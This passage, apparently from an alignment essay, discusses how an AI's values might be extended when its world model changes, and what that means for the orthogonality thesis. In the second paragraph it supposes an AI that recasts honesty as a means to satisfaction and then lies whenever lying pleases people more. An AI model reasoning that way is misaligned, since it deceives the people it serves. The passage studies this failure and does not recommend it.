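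Some strong values may also lack the structure needed to settle new cases. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could be deeply committed to all three causes without ever having ranked them. When Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, such people had to choose, and those with the same earlier commitments could have chosen differently.

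Looking for structure is also risky. *Value systematization* describes how an agent might come to treat its values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. An AI might decide that honesty and keeping promises are both ways of making people satisfied. That would fit most of the examples, but the AI would then lie whenever a lie would satisfy people more.

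### Would the methods preserve any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Changes of ontology might seem to count against it. If an agent has to replace its model of the world to become more intelligent, and many goals lose their meaning when it does, perhaps only some goals are compatible with high intelligence.

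A working method of translation would weaken this argument. De Blanc's search for a map between two models doesn't use the utility function. Once found, the map can translate a goal about diamonds or paperclips as easily as one about human happiness. Armstrong also expects an algorithm for extending values to work for other goals, which is why he worries about capabilities.

But the methods might not preserve all goals equally well. A goal about something that every good model must contain, such as a natural latent, should be easier to carry over than a goal about the ether. ACE favours concepts whose boundaries fall where there are few examples, so it would probably find "get the coin" more easily than "get the coin if the number of enemies is even". A method built on a language model would start with human concepts. If it preserved human goals better than arbitrary ones, that would help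 designers, but the advantage would come from the training data, so it wouldn't show that intelligence itself favours human goals.

Researchers could check this by adding an arbitrary goal to the experiment that replaces a CoinRun agent's world model. If the methods preserved neither goal, the thesis would still be true in the sense that an agent could exist with any combination of goal and intelligence, because designers could write the goal directly in the vocabulary of the final model. The failure would count against the stronger claim that an agent can keep an arbitrary goal while it becomes more intelligent. It would not show that intelligent agents end up with good values. The diamond-making agent in Arbital's example kept acting after its goal no longer corresponded to real diamonds, and that change did not make it kinder.

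If the methods preserved both goals, they would also work for people with harmful ones. Armstrong hopes a pre-aligned AI would be hard to misuse. A fraudster who asked it to polish emails would have to keep it ignorant of the world, or it would work out that the emails were cheating real people. But this protection comes from the moral principles the AI starts with. Armstrong wants to prevent users from removing those principles, which could protect the AIs his company sold but would not stop someone who had learned the method from building an AI with different principles.
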